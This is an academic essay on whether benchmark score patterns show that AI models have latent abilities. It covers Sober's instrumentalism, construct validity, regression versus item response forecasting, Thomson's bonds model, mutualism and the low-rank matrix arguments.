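Sober finds a related flaw in van Fraassen's position. An observation that favours the empirical adequacy of one theory over that of another also favours the truth of the first over the truth of the second. If a model with three skills forecasts better than a model with one, we have evidence favouring the claim that there are three skills over the claim that there is one, even though nobody can observe a skill. The comparison leaves open whether either claim is true, so it helps realists choose between accounts of latent abilities more than it helps them show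 that such abilities exist.

Another reply is that latent abilities would explain why the forecasts succeed, while calling the model empirically adequate only restates that they do. Sober calls the appeal to the best explanation "only a slogan" until somebody says what makes one explanation better than another and why that should affect which theory the evidence supports.

The line between what is observable and what isn't is also harder to draw for AI models than for people. Nobody can see an ability, but anyone with the weights of an open model can print every number it computes while answering a question. If an ability is a pattern in those numbers, researchers can observe it once they know what to look for.

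Some features of capability models seem impossible to determine from the scores. Lewis (2026), in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, argues that this is true of the sizes of the gaps between AI models on the Epoch Capabilities Index. On the S-shaped curve that the index uses, a rise in score from 27% to 50% and a rise from 88% to 95% are almost equal gains in capability. On a straight line cut off at 0% and 100%, the first gain would be more than three times the second. Lewis cites a comparison in which the two shapes fit benchmark data about equally well, with R² values of 0.864 and 0.868.

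Lewis allows that very high and very low scores could in principle favour one curve shape over another. Chess statisticians switched to the S-shaped curve used here because their previous curve predicted too few upsets by weak players. But he thinks extreme scores on AI benchmarks are too noisy to help. The order of AI models is more secure than the sizes of the gaps between them, since a simple ranking correlates with the index at about 0.97. A realist can therefore keep the claim that one AI model is more capable than another and give up the claim that the gap between them is twice as large as some other gap.

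### When a false model predicts better

Sober (2002), in *Instrumentalism, Parsimony, and the Akaike Framework*, rejects Ernest Nagel's suggestion that realism and instrumentalism are much the same in practice. The reasoning behind that suggestion is that if true theories predict best, people seeking truth and people seeking accurate predictions will choose the same theories. Sober builds on his 1994 paper with Malcolm Forster about Akaike's criterion, which scores a statistical model by how well it fits the data, minus one for each adjustable parameter.

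Sober gives the example of two vast fields of corn. Plants sampled from one field average 69 inches tall, and plants sampled from the other average 65. One hypothesis is that the two fields have the same average height. The alternative allows any difference, including zero, and its size is estimated from the data. Two vast fields almost certainly don't have exactly the same average, so the first hypothesis is almost certainly false, while the alternative is true. The first hypothesis may still predict new samples better, because the observed 4-inch gap could be mostly luck.

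Akaike's criterion makes the trade-off exact. Suppose that heights within each field have a standard deviation of 8 inches and that the sample means differ by 4 inches. With 100 plants in each sample, allowing the fields to have different means raises the log probability of the data by 6.25. The criterion subtracts 1 for the extra parameter, so it favors the true hypothesis that the means differ. With five plants in each sample, the increase is only 0.31, so the criterion favors the false hypothesis that the means are equal.

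The same thing can happen with capability dimensions. The expected squared error of a forecast has three parts:

expected squared error = bias² + variance + noise

Bias is the systematic error from leaving something out of a forecasting formula, variance is the error from estimating the formula with limited data, and noise is the error that no formula could predict. Suppose that AI models really do differ along two dimensions. Leaving out the second adds a squared bias of 4, while estimating its effects from only a dozen AI models adds a variance of 9. Leaving it out therefore lowers the expected squared error by 5, even though the second dimension is real.

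The table extends the example to larger data sets, assuming that noise and the other errors contribute 16 in every case and that the extra variance is inversely proportional to the number of AI models.

| AI models in the data | Extra variance from the second dimension | Typical error with one dimension | Typical error with two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 9 | 4.5 | 5.0 |
| 27 | 4 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| 60 | 1.8 | 4.5 | 4.2 |
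| 120 | 0.9 | 4.5 | 4.1 |

One dimension forecasts best with fewer than 27 AI models, and two forecast best from 27 models on, although the number of real dimensions is two throughout. Zeng and Papailiopoulos are therefore not counting abilities when they find that two dimensions forecast best, and neither are Ruan and colleagues when they choose three.

Sober also argues that the choice between models isn't about truth. A simple statistical model is often a special case of a more complex one. For instance, a two-dimensional capability model is a three-dimensional one in which the third dimension has no effect on any score. If the special case is true, the general one is true as well, so the special case can never be more probable, whatever the data. Yet researchers often prefer the special case, which makes sense if they want accurate forecasts but not if they want the model most likely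 to be true. They could instead compare the probability that the third dimension has no effect with the probability that it has some effect. These hypotheses can't both be true, so either could be more probable, but the comparison requires a starting probability for each, and Sober doubts that anyone can justify a high starting probability for exactly no effect.

Scientists often work with assumptions they know to be false. Sober describes biologists who test whether DNA has changed at exactly the same rate in two lines of descent. They can be nearly certain beforehand that it hasn't, but they sometimes keep the assumption after seeing the data. Similarly, the Rasch model assumes that all questions are equally discriminating. This is almost certainly false for any real benchmark, but with few AI models, the Rasch model may still give better forecasts than a model that estimates a separate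 discrimination for every question.

A realist can reply that the second dimension in the example is real. The forecaster leaves it out because there are too few AI models to estimate it, and adds it back once there are enough. The argument therefore shows that forecasting accuracy is an unreliable way to count abilities, not that there are none. Sober also grants that if we knew the right value for every parameter of the true hypothesis, no other hypothesis would predict better.

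Sober describes his position as "instrumentalism for models, realism for fitted models". On this view, a statistical model whose parameters have not been set is a tool to judge by its predictions, but once they have values, we can ask how close the fitted model is to the truth. In the corn example, we may judge that equal averages are closer to the truth than a gap of exactly 4 inches, even though we believe neither. "Close to the truth" here means that the fitted model assigns observations probabilities close to the real ones. A capability model could be close to the truth in this sense and still be wrong about what causes the scores.

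Akaike's theorem assumes that new data come from the same source as the old, with the same distribution of inputs and the same relationship between inputs and results. Developers keep changing how they train AI models, so forecasts for new ones often don't meet this condition. The registered forecasts of Ruan and colleagues stayed accurate for later, stronger AI models, which the theorem doesn't guarantee. Realists can say that the formulas kept working because the abilities behind the scores stayed the same. Instrumentalists need only the weaker assumption that the relationships between scores stayed the same, whatever the reason.

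Sober thinks the same scientist can be a realist about one problem and an instrumentalist about another. A developer deciding which benchmarks to skip needs only accurate predictions, but a researcher who wants to know why an AI model fails at a task needs a true account of the causes.

### Differences among AI models and structure within one

Instrumentalists can also use Borsboom and colleagues' point that latent variable models describe differences between test-takers. They can accept that the differences among AI models follow a simple pattern but deny that we can infer from it how any one model works.

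If every AI model in a table has some ability to the same degree, that ability can't show up as a dimension. Nearly every benchmark question requires understanding written language, for example, but if all the models do this equally well, their scores won't differ because of it. Adding models that read English badly could make reading English the largest dimension in the table, even though the original models haven't changed. Ruan and colleagues acknowledge that this kind of analysis depends heavily on which models and benchmarks it includes.

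A dimension can also be misleading about an individual AI model. In the following made-up example, each model gets extra training on maths.

| AI model | Maths | Writing | Maths after extra training | Writing after extra training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 45 | 50 | 40 |
| B | 60 | 65 | 70 | 60 |
| C | 80 | 85 | 90 | 80 |

Maths and writing scores correlate perfectly both before and after the extra training, and each time one dimension reproduces the whole table. But the training improves maths and makes writing worse in all three AI models, whereas if the dimension were a single ability inside each model, we would expect both scores to improve. The dimension is still useful for forecasting. If another AI model from the original group scores 70 on maths, its writing score is probably about 75.

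Lewis suggests that a single axis works well for AI models because they are similar to one another, as human brains are. He expects a much weaker pattern if AI models took IQ tests or people took AI benchmarks. He also thinks the axis for people and the axis for AI models are only weakly correlated, which would explain why AI models' strengths look so uneven to us. He compares this to a bat's view of humans, who would seem to have astonishing vision and terrible biosonar. If he is right, a general dimension partly reflects which group researchers chose to compare.

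Realists can point to Ruan and colleagues' finding that, within each model family, the first component rises almost linearly with log compute. Because developers vary compute on purpose, this is stronger evidence than a comparison of unrelated models. However, the members of a family are still separately trained networks. The finding indicates that more compute goes with higher scores on many benchmarks at once, but it doesn't show whether the improvement comes from one ability or many.

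Some ability estimates, such as those from Zhou and colleagues' ADeLe system, use only one AI model's results, without comparing it with other models. But these estimates describe the model's behaviour, and a fall in success from easy to hard questions doesn't show what inside the network causes that fall.

Realists could reply most directly by finding the abilities inside the network. Mechanistic interpretability researchers look for the parts of AI models that produce particular behaviours. Freiesleben thinks their results give realists only partial support so far, because most concern narrow matters such as the location of Paris, the Golden Gate Bridge or how to add numbers. He says that to make the case for an ability like reasoning, researchers would need to show a robust link between internal structures and the many kinds of behaviour we call reasoning.

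### Capabilities as places in a network

Freiesleben takes a position between realism and instrumentalism, in which a term such as "reasoning" gets its meaning from a network of relations. This position goes back to Cronbach and Meehl, who introduced construct validity, the question of whether a test measures the attribute researchers say it measures. They define a construct as a postulated attribute of people that shows up in test performance. Its meaning comes from statements about how people who have it will behave in various situations, and with what probability.

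Cronbach and Meehl illustrate this with the test that predicts sweating, supposing a correlation of 0.50. We can use the test to predict sweating without interpreting the correlation. But if somebody says the test measures proneness to anxiety, we can ask for more evidence, since the students might sweat because they are academically ambitious. Cronbach and Meehl then imagine more results. Test scores correlate at 0.45 with how tense the students' friends rate them, at 0.55 with how much electric shocks disrupt their thinking, and at 0.68 with an established anxiety scale. They have almost no correlation with the students' social class, career aims or values, which makes ambition an unlikely explanation. If the current theory of anxiety predicts this whole pattern, including the near-zero correlations, we can be fairly confident that the test measures anxiety.

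Freiesleben applies this approach to language models. He describes a nomological network as a web of constructs, observable variables and testable relations between them. He recommends that researchers write one down before they build a benchmark, and suggests starting from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory of human abilities. That theory has narrow tasks at the bottom, broad capabilities such as reasoning and memory in the middle, and a general factor at the top.

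To measure reasoning, for example, researchers would build benchmarks for several reasoning tasks, such as continuing sequences, judging syllogisms and planning. Scores on different benchmarks for the same task should agree, and if people want to use the scores for a practical purpose, such as choosing an AI model to fill in tax forms, the scores should predict success at it. The reasoning score is a weighted average of the task scores. Across many AI models, it should correlate with capabilities that the theory relates to reasoning, such as working memory, and be independent of those that the theory treats as separate, such as emotional intelligence.

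On this view, a successful forecast confirms one connection in the network. How much it supports an interpretation depends on whether the theory predicted that connection. In Ruan and colleagues' forecasts, a programming benchmark has a large weight in predicting performance on agent tasks. This fits the idea that the benchmark measures a general programming ability, since many of those tasks involve operating software. But a pronoun test also has a large weight in forecasting subtraction, which no theory of arithmetic would predict. A good forecast can therefore be evidence against a proposed interpretation.

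The missing correlations are harder to find in AI models because benchmark scores tend to correlate positively, as in Zhu's study. If scores on nearly every benchmark predict scores on the others, a good forecast is weak evidence that a dimension is reasoning rather than memory or knowledge. Researchers could try to remove the general dimension first and test whether the remaining differences follow the pattern the theory predicts.

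Some studies suggest that AI models can be very good at reasoning and very bad at working memory, which doesn't fit the theory of human abilities. The benchmarks could be poor, the theory could be wrong for AI models, or both. Freiesleben would usually suspect the benchmarks first, because researchers are only beginning to develop good practice for designing them. That is reasonable for now, but if researchers blamed the benchmarks every time, no result could count against the theory. He accepts that the theory may have to change, and says that changing it would also change what "reasoning" means.

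Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, distinguish the conclusions that people draw from a benchmark score. A large random sample of questions that developers didn't use in training is enough to infer how an AI model will do on more questions of the same kind. A conclusion about other tasks, or about a broad concept such as image classification, needs further assumptions and separate evidence for each. Forecasting tests like those of Ruan and colleagues check whether results carry over from one task to another, but they don't by themselves justify calling a component "reasoning".

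Freiesleben answers two objections from Borsboom. First, Borsboom argues that a network gives a term a meaning without giving it anything to refer to. Phlogiston, the substance chemists once thought burning things released, had a clear place in a network of chemical relations but didn't exist. Borsboom also doubts that networks in psychology are precise enough to single out one attribute. Freiesleben replies that this second problem is practical. Psychologists can't give the same people hundreds of tests, but AI researchers can build much richer networks because they can easily run more benchmarks on the same model.

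Richer networks would add precision, but they can't always separate properties that rise and fall together. If larger AI models were always better at reasoning, size and reasoning ability would have the same correlations with every benchmark, however many benchmarks researchers added. Adding benchmarks also doesn't give a term like "reasoning ability" something to refer to, and Freiesleben doesn't claim that it does.

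Borsboom's other objection is that correlations, however large, are never enough to show that a test measures something. Freiesleben accepts that correlations fall short of Borsboom's causal standard. But if latent causes exist, they should produce systematic correlations, so a network that fits the data is at least a necessary condition for the realist's claim. Even if no such causes exist, he thinks the fit partly justifies describing AI models in the language of human psychology.

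Cronbach and Meehl use the history of the thermometer to show how a measure can come to support a stronger interpretation. People first valued mercury columns because the readings roughly agreed with their sense of warmth. The columns then proved more reliable than touch. Different observers got the same readings, and samples of the same material melted at nearly the same reading. Later, kinetic theory explained mercury's expansion in terms of the motion of particles too small to see. Capability dimensions roughly agree with people's impressions of which AI models are better, and they forecast many scores, but nobody has yet explained them with a theory comparable to kinetic theory.

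## Can models that posit no latent abilities forecast as well?

The third premise of the realist argument is that forecasts would probably fail if AI models had no latent abilities. One way to challenge it is to compare forecasting methods that assume such abilities with methods that don't. If both do equally well, forecasting doesn't require the assumption. But the methods that don't assume abilities might still work because AI models have them, so we also have to ask whether scores would predict one another without a general ability underlying them.

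### Regression against item response models

Most direct comparisons involve predicting an AI model's score on a whole benchmark when a developer can afford to run only some of the questions. Earlier AI models have already answered every question. An item response model estimates the new model's ability from the answers it has given, then computes the new model's chance of getting each remaining question right.

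Ridge regression leaves out the ability. Its forecast is a constant plus a weighted sum of the new model's answers, counting 1 for right and 0 for wrong. The weights are those that minimize the following quantity over the earlier AI models:

sum of (actual score − forecast)² + λ × sum of (weights)²

When there are more questions than AI models, many sets of weights would reproduce the earlier scores perfectly. The λ term determines which set is used by penalizing large weights. Kernel ridge regression can also account for pairs of questions, so that getting both right counts for more or less than the two added together.

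*Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression* (Bowyer, Locatelli and Cao, 2026) compares regression with an item response method on seven benchmarks from a public leaderboard. It fits each method to 30 AI models, then forecasts other models' full scores from their answers to 10% of the questions. The regression uses questions that are informative about the full score and overlap little with one another. The item response method, gp-IRT, uses questions that represent the whole benchmark and blends its forecast with a weighted average of the observed answers.

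The table gives the typical error in percentage points. For the last two columns, the researchers fitted the methods only to weaker AI models and tested them on the top 30%.

| Method | Ordinary test | Fitted to models from the bottom 50% | Fitted to models from the bottom 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel ridge regression | 1.9 | 11.4 | 8.6 |
| Item response (gp-IRT) | 2.4 | 4.3 | 4.1 |
| Average of a random sample | 3.5 | 3.8 | 3.8 |
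| Random sample with bias correction | 3.0 | 3.6 | 3.5 |

Regression gave the best forecasts in the ordinary test, but only partly because of the questions it chose. When Bowyer and colleagues applied kernel ridge regression to the questions that gp-IRT had chosen, it still forecast better than gp-IRT.

Zhang, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark*, found much the same with an even simpler method. Across 19 benchmarks, they picked 50 questions at random and fitted a ridge regression to the answers. Its average error was 2.9 points, compared with 3.3 for gp-IRT, 3.5 for a purer item response method called P-IRT, and 4.8 for averaging the 50 answers.

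Regression's lead depends on the amount of data. With 200 questions instead of 50, P-IRT had a lower average error than ridge regression (1.3 points versus 1.5). When Bowyer and colleagues had very few earlier AI models to fit, gp-IRT had the lowest errors. They attribute this to gp-IRT choosing representative questions, since data from a handful of AI models isn't enough to identify the most informative ones.

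Regression can also forecast scores on whole benchmarks from scores on others. Plain regressions scored near the top in the BenchPress comparison. *SimBA* (2025) describes a similar test that used a representative subset of datasets to predict AI models' scores on the rest. Ridge regression and a method that averages the scores of similar AI models did better in that test than small neural networks.

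### AI models better than those seen before

The ordinary tests draw the old and new AI models from the same pool, but developers more often want to test a model that is better than its predecessors. Regression predicts poorly in that case. When Bowyer and colleagues fitted it to the weaker half of the AI models and tested it on the top 30%, its error rose almost sixfold, and the share of AI model pairs it ranked correctly fell from 92% to 76%. For gp-IRT, that share fell only from 90% to 87%.

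Zhang and colleagues used the same split on their 19 benchmarks, with 50 questions per AI model.

| Method | Error in the ordinary test | Error on better models |
|---|---|---|
| Ridge regression | 2.9 | 13.6 |
| Low-rank matrix completion | 3.7 | 14.9 |
| P-IRT | 3.5 | 5.1 |
| gp-IRT | 3.3 | 4.7 |
| Average of a random sample | 4.8 | 4.6 |
| Random sample with bias correction | 3.3 | 4.0 |

The researchers also measured how much more often pairs of AI models get the same questions right and wrong than chance would produce. For almost every method except random sampling, prediction errors tended to be larger for AI models that were less like the earlier ones, so the methods had mostly learned how that earlier kind of model behaves.

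The bias correction comes from a technique called augmented inverse propensity weighting (AIPW), which Zhang and colleagues adapted from other areas of statistics. For each new AI model, it fits a regression that predicts the model's answer to a question from earlier models' answers to the same question. It then adjusts the average on the sampled questions:

estimate = sample average + share of questions not sampled × (predicted average on the other questions − predicted average on the sampled ones)

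Suppose an AI model gets 60% of 50 sampled questions right on a benchmark of 1,000. The regression predicts 55% on those 50 questions and 50% on the other 950, so the sample was probably slightly easier than the full benchmark. The estimate is 60 + 0.95 × (50 − 55), or about 55%. If earlier models' answers don't help predict the new model's, the two predicted averages will be nearly equal and the estimate will stay close to the sample average, so bad predictions add little error.

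AIPW, which assumes no latent ability, beat the plain sample average on 18 of the 19 benchmarks, although the gain was modest (about 13% on average, and only 2% with 200 questions).

### What realists should have expected

If difficulty is a property of a question and ability is a property of an AI model, difficulties estimated from weak AI models should also apply to strong ones. Regression weights need not, because they only describe how answers and scores were related in one group of AI models. Realists should therefore have expected item response models to keep predicting well when applied to stronger AI models, and regression to fail.

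The results partly match this. Regression became far less accurate, while the error of gp-IRT less than doubled. Low-rank matrix completion did as badly as regression even though it also uses a few dimensions, so having few dimensions wasn't enough on its own. But the item response methods did no better than the average of a random sample, which ignores the earlier AI models, so what they had learned about the questions from weaker models didn't help them forecast stronger ones.

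Realists can attribute the forecast errors to the data. If nearly all the weak AI models fail a question, their answers hardly show whether it is hard or extremely hard, so its estimated difficulty may be far off. Forecasts should then improve when the fitting set includes stronger AI models. But fitting on the bottom 70% of AI models instead of the bottom 50% cut gp-IRT's error only from 4.3 to 4.1 points, a difference well within the margin of error.

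A better answer is that random sampling solves an easier problem, because it measures the new AI model directly on the benchmark in question. A sample of maths questions by itself gives no forecast of a coding score. The claim that a few abilities affect many different tasks is about forecasting from one kind of task to another, which these comparisons don't test. They are therefore only weak evidence about latent abilities, whether a latent-ability model loses to a random sample or beats regression on questions from a single benchmark.

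Instrumentalists can also question why the item response methods stayed accurate. These methods use an S-shaped curve, while ridge regression uses a straight line, and the curve's shape may matter more to their accuracy than the latent ability does. Ruan and colleagues' formulas pass a weighted sum of observed scores through an S-shaped curve without estimating a latent variable, and they stayed fairly accurate for stronger AI models.

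Bowyer and colleagues also tested a different kind of shift by leaving a whole family of AI models out of the fitting. The error of kernel ridge regression hardly changed (1.90 to 1.92 points), while that of gp-IRT rose from 2.33 to 2.61. A realist would predict the opposite, because abilities should carry over from one developer's models to another's, but the rise is small enough to be chance.

Comparing forecast accuracy may not show, even in principle, whether latent abilities exist. Suppose a single ability does underlie all the scores, as in a one-factor model. The best linear forecast of a new score is still a weighted sum of the known scores, and with enough data, regression will find those weights without assuming an ability. Making that assumption improves the forecast only when data are scarce.

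Regression can thus forecast well whether or not latent abilities exist. To undermine the third premise, an instrumentalist has to describe a world in which scores predict one another even though no general ability exists.

### Many small elements

Godfrey Thomson, a British psychologist and critic of Spearman, realized as early as 1914 that mental tests could correlate without a general factor, according to *A New Lease of Life for Thomson's Bonds Model of Intelligence* (Bartholomew, Deary and Lawn, 2009). In his model, the mind contains many independent elements, or "bonds". Each test draws on a random share of them, and a person's score is the sum of the elements drawn.

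Suppose there are N elements, all varying equally from person to person. One test draws on a share p₁ and another on a share p₂. The variances of the two scores are proportional to p₁N and p₂N. On average the tests have p₁p₂N elements in common, and their covariance is proportional to that number. The correlation is the covariance divided by the square root of the product of the variances:

r = p₁p₂N / √(p₁N × p₂N) = √(p₁p₂)

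Two tests that each draw on half of the elements therefore correlate at 0.5, although no element affects every test. With ten such tests, the largest eigenvalue of the correlation table (the variance of the first principal component) is 1 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.5. The total variance is 10, so the first component accounts for 55% of it and each of the other nine accounts for 5%.

The table shows how the result depends on the share. The last column gives the variance in one test that the other nine can predict.

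| Share of elements per test | Correlation between tests | First component | Predictable from the other nine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 28% | 14% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 55% | 45% |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 82% | 78% |

To fit AI benchmarks, Thomson's model would need a large share. Zhu's twelve benchmarks had an average rank correlation of 0.79, which corresponds to a share of about 0.79. With that share, the model gives a first component with 81% of the variance and lets eleven benchmarks predict 77% of the variance in the twelfth. Zhu found that the first component had 79% of the variance, and that a plain average of the other scores predicted 77% on the four benchmarks of main interest. This match doesn't support Thomson's model in particular, because any theory that implies the same correlations would fit equally well, but it does show that scores can be this predictable without a general ability.

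Thomson's model also satisfies Spearman's stricter equation. Both r₁₂ × r₃₄ and r₁₃ × r₂₄ equal √(p₁p₂p₃p₄), so a one-factor model fits perfectly, with √p as each test's loading. Realists therefore can't cite that equation as evidence for a general ability rather than many small elements.

For an AI model, the elements might be facts, patterns and small skills picked up in training. They probably don't vary independently, because more training is likely to add many of them at once. This would make benchmarks correlate even if each benchmark drew on a much smaller share of them.

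### Is Thomson's model really a rival?

*Measuring mental capacity* concludes that the two models are "statistically indistinguishable", even though they imply radically different accounts of how the brain works. Tredoux (2025), in *A gaggle of g's*, argues that the difference is smaller than it looks. Thomson refused to commit to the view that his model describes how the mind physically works, and Tredoux says Thomson's model amounts to Spearman's ideas restated from a different starting point.

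Realists about AI capabilities can make a similar point. In Thomson's model, the general factor behaves like the sum of all a person's elements. A test that draws on a share p of the elements correlates with that sum at √p, which is also the test's loading on the factor. If benchmarks draw on four-fifths of the elements, an AI model with a high total will do well on nearly all the benchmarks, and it seems natural to call that model generally more capable.

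A total is a real property, but it is what Borsboom and colleagues call formative, because its elements make it up. It doesn't cause the scores in the way a single ability would. Adding one element to an AI model raises scores only on the benchmarks that draw on that element, whereas improving a general ability should raise scores on all the benchmarks.

*The Thomson Ability-Sampling Model* suggests that the geometry of the scores might also distinguish the two models. With one factor and ten tests, the expected scores of all test-takers lie on a straight line in ten-dimensional space. Thomson's model doesn't restrict them to a line when there are more elements than tests. Noise blurs the line, but researchers can average out much of the noise by testing an AI model many times. The comparison would only work if the error terms are purely noise. If each test also has a stable component of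 its own, as in Spearman's version, the expected scores spread out in all directions under both models.

### Abilities that help one another grow

In 2006, the psychologist Han van der Maas and colleagues raised difficulties with both Spearman's and Thomson's models and proposed a third, mutualism. Mental processes start out unrelated but help one another develop. A child with a good memory may learn better strategies, for example, and better strategies make things easier to remember. Each process i eventually settles at a level x that depends on its own limit K and on help from the others:

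xᵢ = Kᵢ + sum over all other processes j of (Mᵢⱼ × xⱼ)

Here Mᵢⱼ measures how much process j helps process i. Suppose there are ten processes whose limits vary independently and by the same amount from person to person, and every Mᵢⱼ is 0.075. Solving the ten equations gives a correlation of about 0.50 between any two processes. If each test measures one process, the first component accounts for about 55% of the variance, as in Thomson's model with a share of one half.

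Something similar could happen in AI training. Learning to program might help an AI model reason in steps, and that might help it with maths. The scores would end up closely related even though there was no general ability at the start.

Mutualism is easier to test on AI models than on children because developers can save copies of a network throughout training. If the processes begin independently and then help one another, scores should generally become more correlated during training. A general ability that operated from the start should produce correlations early. Differences in size or data between networks could also produce early correlations, so researchers would have to hold those constant.

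Both alternatives still include hidden properties, since Thomson's elements and the processes in mutualism are as unobservable as Spearman's general factor. But both explain the correlations without attributing them to a few common causes. They therefore challenge the claim that AI models have a few latent abilities more than the claim that they have any latent abilities at all.

### Networks and factors that fit identically

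Mutualism is one kind of network model, in which the correlations come from direct links between the things measured. Psychometricians have proved that some network models fit any data exactly as well as a latent variable model. Two test questions are enough to show how.

| Outcome | Probability |
|---|---|
| Both right | 3/6 |
| Only the first right | 1/6 |
| Only the second right | 1/6 |
| Neither right | 1/6 |

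A network model explains the table by a link between the two questions. A test-taker who has the skill for the first question has a 75% chance of getting the second right, and one who lacks it has a 50% chance. A latent variable model can explain the same table without a link, by dividing test-takers into two equally large groups. Members of the strong group get each question right 90% of the time, members of the weak group 43% of the time, and within each group the two answers are independent. Apart from rounding, the two models give every outcome the same probability.

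The proof for longer tests starts from a network in which every pair of questions has an equally strong link, c. The probability of a complete set of answers is proportional to

exp(sum of bᵢ for the questions answered correctly + c × number of pairs answered correctly)

where bᵢ is the easiness of question i. Someone who gets s questions right has s(s − 1)/2 correct pairs, so the formula contains the term exp(cs²/2). A standard identity turns this into an average over a variable θ with a normal distribution:

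exp(cs²/2) = average of exp(√c × θ × s)

The squared total is gone and s is a sum over questions, so for a fixed θ each question contributes a separate factor and the answers are independent. The log-odds of a correct answer to question i are √c × θ + bᵢ − c/2. This is the Rasch equation, with √c × θ as the ability and c/2 − bᵢ as the difficulty. Although the network contains no ability, anyone who fits a Rasch model with a suitable spread of abilities will find one. Networks with more complicated patterns of links correspond to item response models with several dimensions.

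Because the two models give every pattern of answers the same probability, no scores can favour one over the other, even scores held out from fitting. Experiments could still distinguish them, because if the link between two questions is real, teaching an AI model the skill behind one should improve its chances on the other. The link would have to be between skills rather than between answers, since evaluators normally ask each benchmark question in a separate session, where one answer can't affect the next.

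This weakens the third premise, at least as a claim about a few latent abilities. A successful forecast is much weaker evidence if false hypotheses often forecast well too, and Thomson's model, mutualism and equivalent networks are reasons to think they might. How often they would do so depends on how plausible these mechanisms are for AI models, which we can't learn from the mathematics.

### A hidden variable can always be found

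In common cause reasoning, we look for a hidden variable that makes the correlations disappear when we hold it fixed. In 1981, the philosopher Patrick Suppes and his colleague Mario Zanotti proved that such a variable exists for any set of right-or-wrong results in which every complete pattern of answers has a definite probability, so this requirement is too easy to meet.

The simplest way to construct such a hidden variable is to use the complete pattern of answers. Test-takers with the same pattern get the same questions right, so no correlations between answers remain among them. The theorem's condition can fail in quantum physics, where some measurements can't be made together, but it holds for a benchmark because an AI model can answer every question on it.

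Such a variable is hardly an ability, since it needs up to 1,024 values for ten questions and more than 10³⁰ for a hundred. It is also useless for forecasting, because nobody can know its value without knowing all the answers. The theorem therefore shows that local independence alone is no evidence of a latent ability. It doesn't show that one or two dimensions will always be enough, and it doesn't explain why a few dimensions sometimes predict answers that weren't used to find them.

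### Why large tables look low-rank

Low rank might also have a mathematical explanation. Udell and Townsend (2017), in *Why are Big Data Matrices Approximately Low Rank?*, ask why it appears in data as different as film ratings, medical records and genomes. They argue that "low rank structure can persist even without an underlying physical reason", whereas researchers usually explain each case separately, for instance by saying that a few genres determine people's taste in films.

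They assume that each row and each column of a table has its own list of hidden properties, which can run to thousands of entries. Each cell is a smooth function of its row's list and its column's list. For a score matrix, the lists would describe an AI model and a benchmark. The proof first approximates the function by a polynomial, which turns every cell into the product of two very long lists of numbers. It then uses a well-known result, the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, to squeeze the long lists into much shorter ones while nearly preserving all the products. The length of the short lists limits the rank. For a table with m rows and n columns, the rank needed is at most

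8 × log(m + n + 1) × (1 + 2(C₁ + C₂ + 1)/ε)²

where ε is the largest error allowed in any cell, as a fraction of the function's maximum, and C₁ and C₂ depend on the function. The logarithm makes the bound grow very slowly. In a large enough table, the rank would be tiny compared with the number of rows, however many hidden properties there were.

Real score matrices are far too small for the theorem to restrict their rank. For the 84 AI models and 133 benchmarks of Zeng and Papailiopoulos, 8 × log(218) is about 43. Even if C₁ and C₂ were zero and errors as large as the maximum score were acceptable, the bound would be 388, but a table with 84 rows can't have a rank above 84 anyway. With a more useful error of 5%, the bound rises to about 72,000, and the theorem would start to restrict the rank only in a table with more than 170,000 AI models and as many benchmarks.

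The theorem is also weaker than originally claimed. Budzinskiy (2024), in *When big data actually are low-rank*, accepts the proof but rejects the claim that the bound is independent of the number of hidden properties, which enters through C₁ and C₂. The original proof's estimates of these constants exceed kᵏ for k hidden properties, which is ten billion when k is 10.

Budzinskiy proves that the claim does hold for three narrower classes of function, including those that depend only on the product of the two lists or on the distance between them. But a rank that is low for the size of a table can still be very large. For the product itself, with an error of 0.1, his upper bound on the rank is lower than the number of rows only when a table has more than about 19,000 rows and columns, and at 100,000 the bound is 21,713. The size of a score matrix therefore can't explain why two dimensions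 forecast it best. The explanation has to be more specific, such as the strong correlations that Thomson's model and mutualism can produce, together with noise that hides the weaker dimensions.

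## Why one dimension dominates: shared ability, model scale or developers' priorities

A common ability is only one possible explanation for correlated scores. AI models also differ in size, training date, and how well their developers prepared them for the kinds of task that benchmarks contain. Any of these differences could raise many scores at once, and several may contribute together.

### Deep and contingent worlds

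In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* (2025), Greg Burnham describes two worlds in which benchmark scores would look much the same. In the "deep" world, a single ability governs how well AI models do at tasks that seem unrelated. Developers can only raise that ability, which makes the model better at everything. In the "contingent" world, models have many separate abilities, each of which takes unrelated work to improve. Developers do all of that work because customers want models that can do many things.

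The contingent world, like Thomson's model, can produce a general dimension without a general ability. A developer with twice the resources can do twice as much work on maths, coding and law, and will lead on all three even if progress in one never helps with another.

Burnham finds examples of both worlds in the history of AI. AlphaGo played Go better than any human but could do nothing else. Early language models learned only to predict the next word of loosely filtered web text, yet they beat specialized systems at many language tasks.

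Today's leaderboards contain few specialized systems like AlphaGo. Epoch AI warns that its Capabilities Index may give a highly specialized model a low score even if the model is very capable in its own field. If a leaderboard contained only such specialists, each would lead on one benchmark and do badly on the rest, so there would be no general dimension. The general dimension we see therefore depends partly on developers' decision to build general-purpose models.

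Burnham ran a principal component analysis on the scores behind the index. He kept benchmarks from 2023 onwards and AI models with at least eight scores, and estimated missing scores from the five most similar AI models. The first component accounted for about half of the variance. Its weights were all positive and fairly even, ranging from 0.19 to 0.30 among the twelve largest. The second component was only just larger than random data would produce, and the others looked like noise.

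The second component has positive weights on benchmarks that test AI models as agents, such as The Agent Company and OSWorld, and negative weights on tests of vision and the hardest tier of FrontierMath. Burnham couldn't interpret it until a colleague looked at the table and said, "it's Claude". The five models with the highest scores on it were all Claude models from Anthropic, and the five with the lowest were all from OpenAI.

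Burnham counts this as "a bit of evidence" for the contingent world. Anthropic had concentrated on agentic coding, and its AI models of that time were not exceptional at advanced maths, so work on coding had apparently not improved maths much. But he considers the evidence weak, because the component is barely distinguishable from noise and his way of filling gaps in the data may have exaggerated it, since the AI models most similar to a Claude model are often other Claude models. Even if the component is real, it shows only that abilities can vary separately to some extent, and doesn't explain why the first component is so large.

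He finds stronger evidence in developers' spending on specialized training data, such as practice environments for particular industries. Developers would have less reason to buy these if one ability drove performance on every task. But training in such environments might also improve performance elsewhere, in which case the spending would be consistent with the deep world too.

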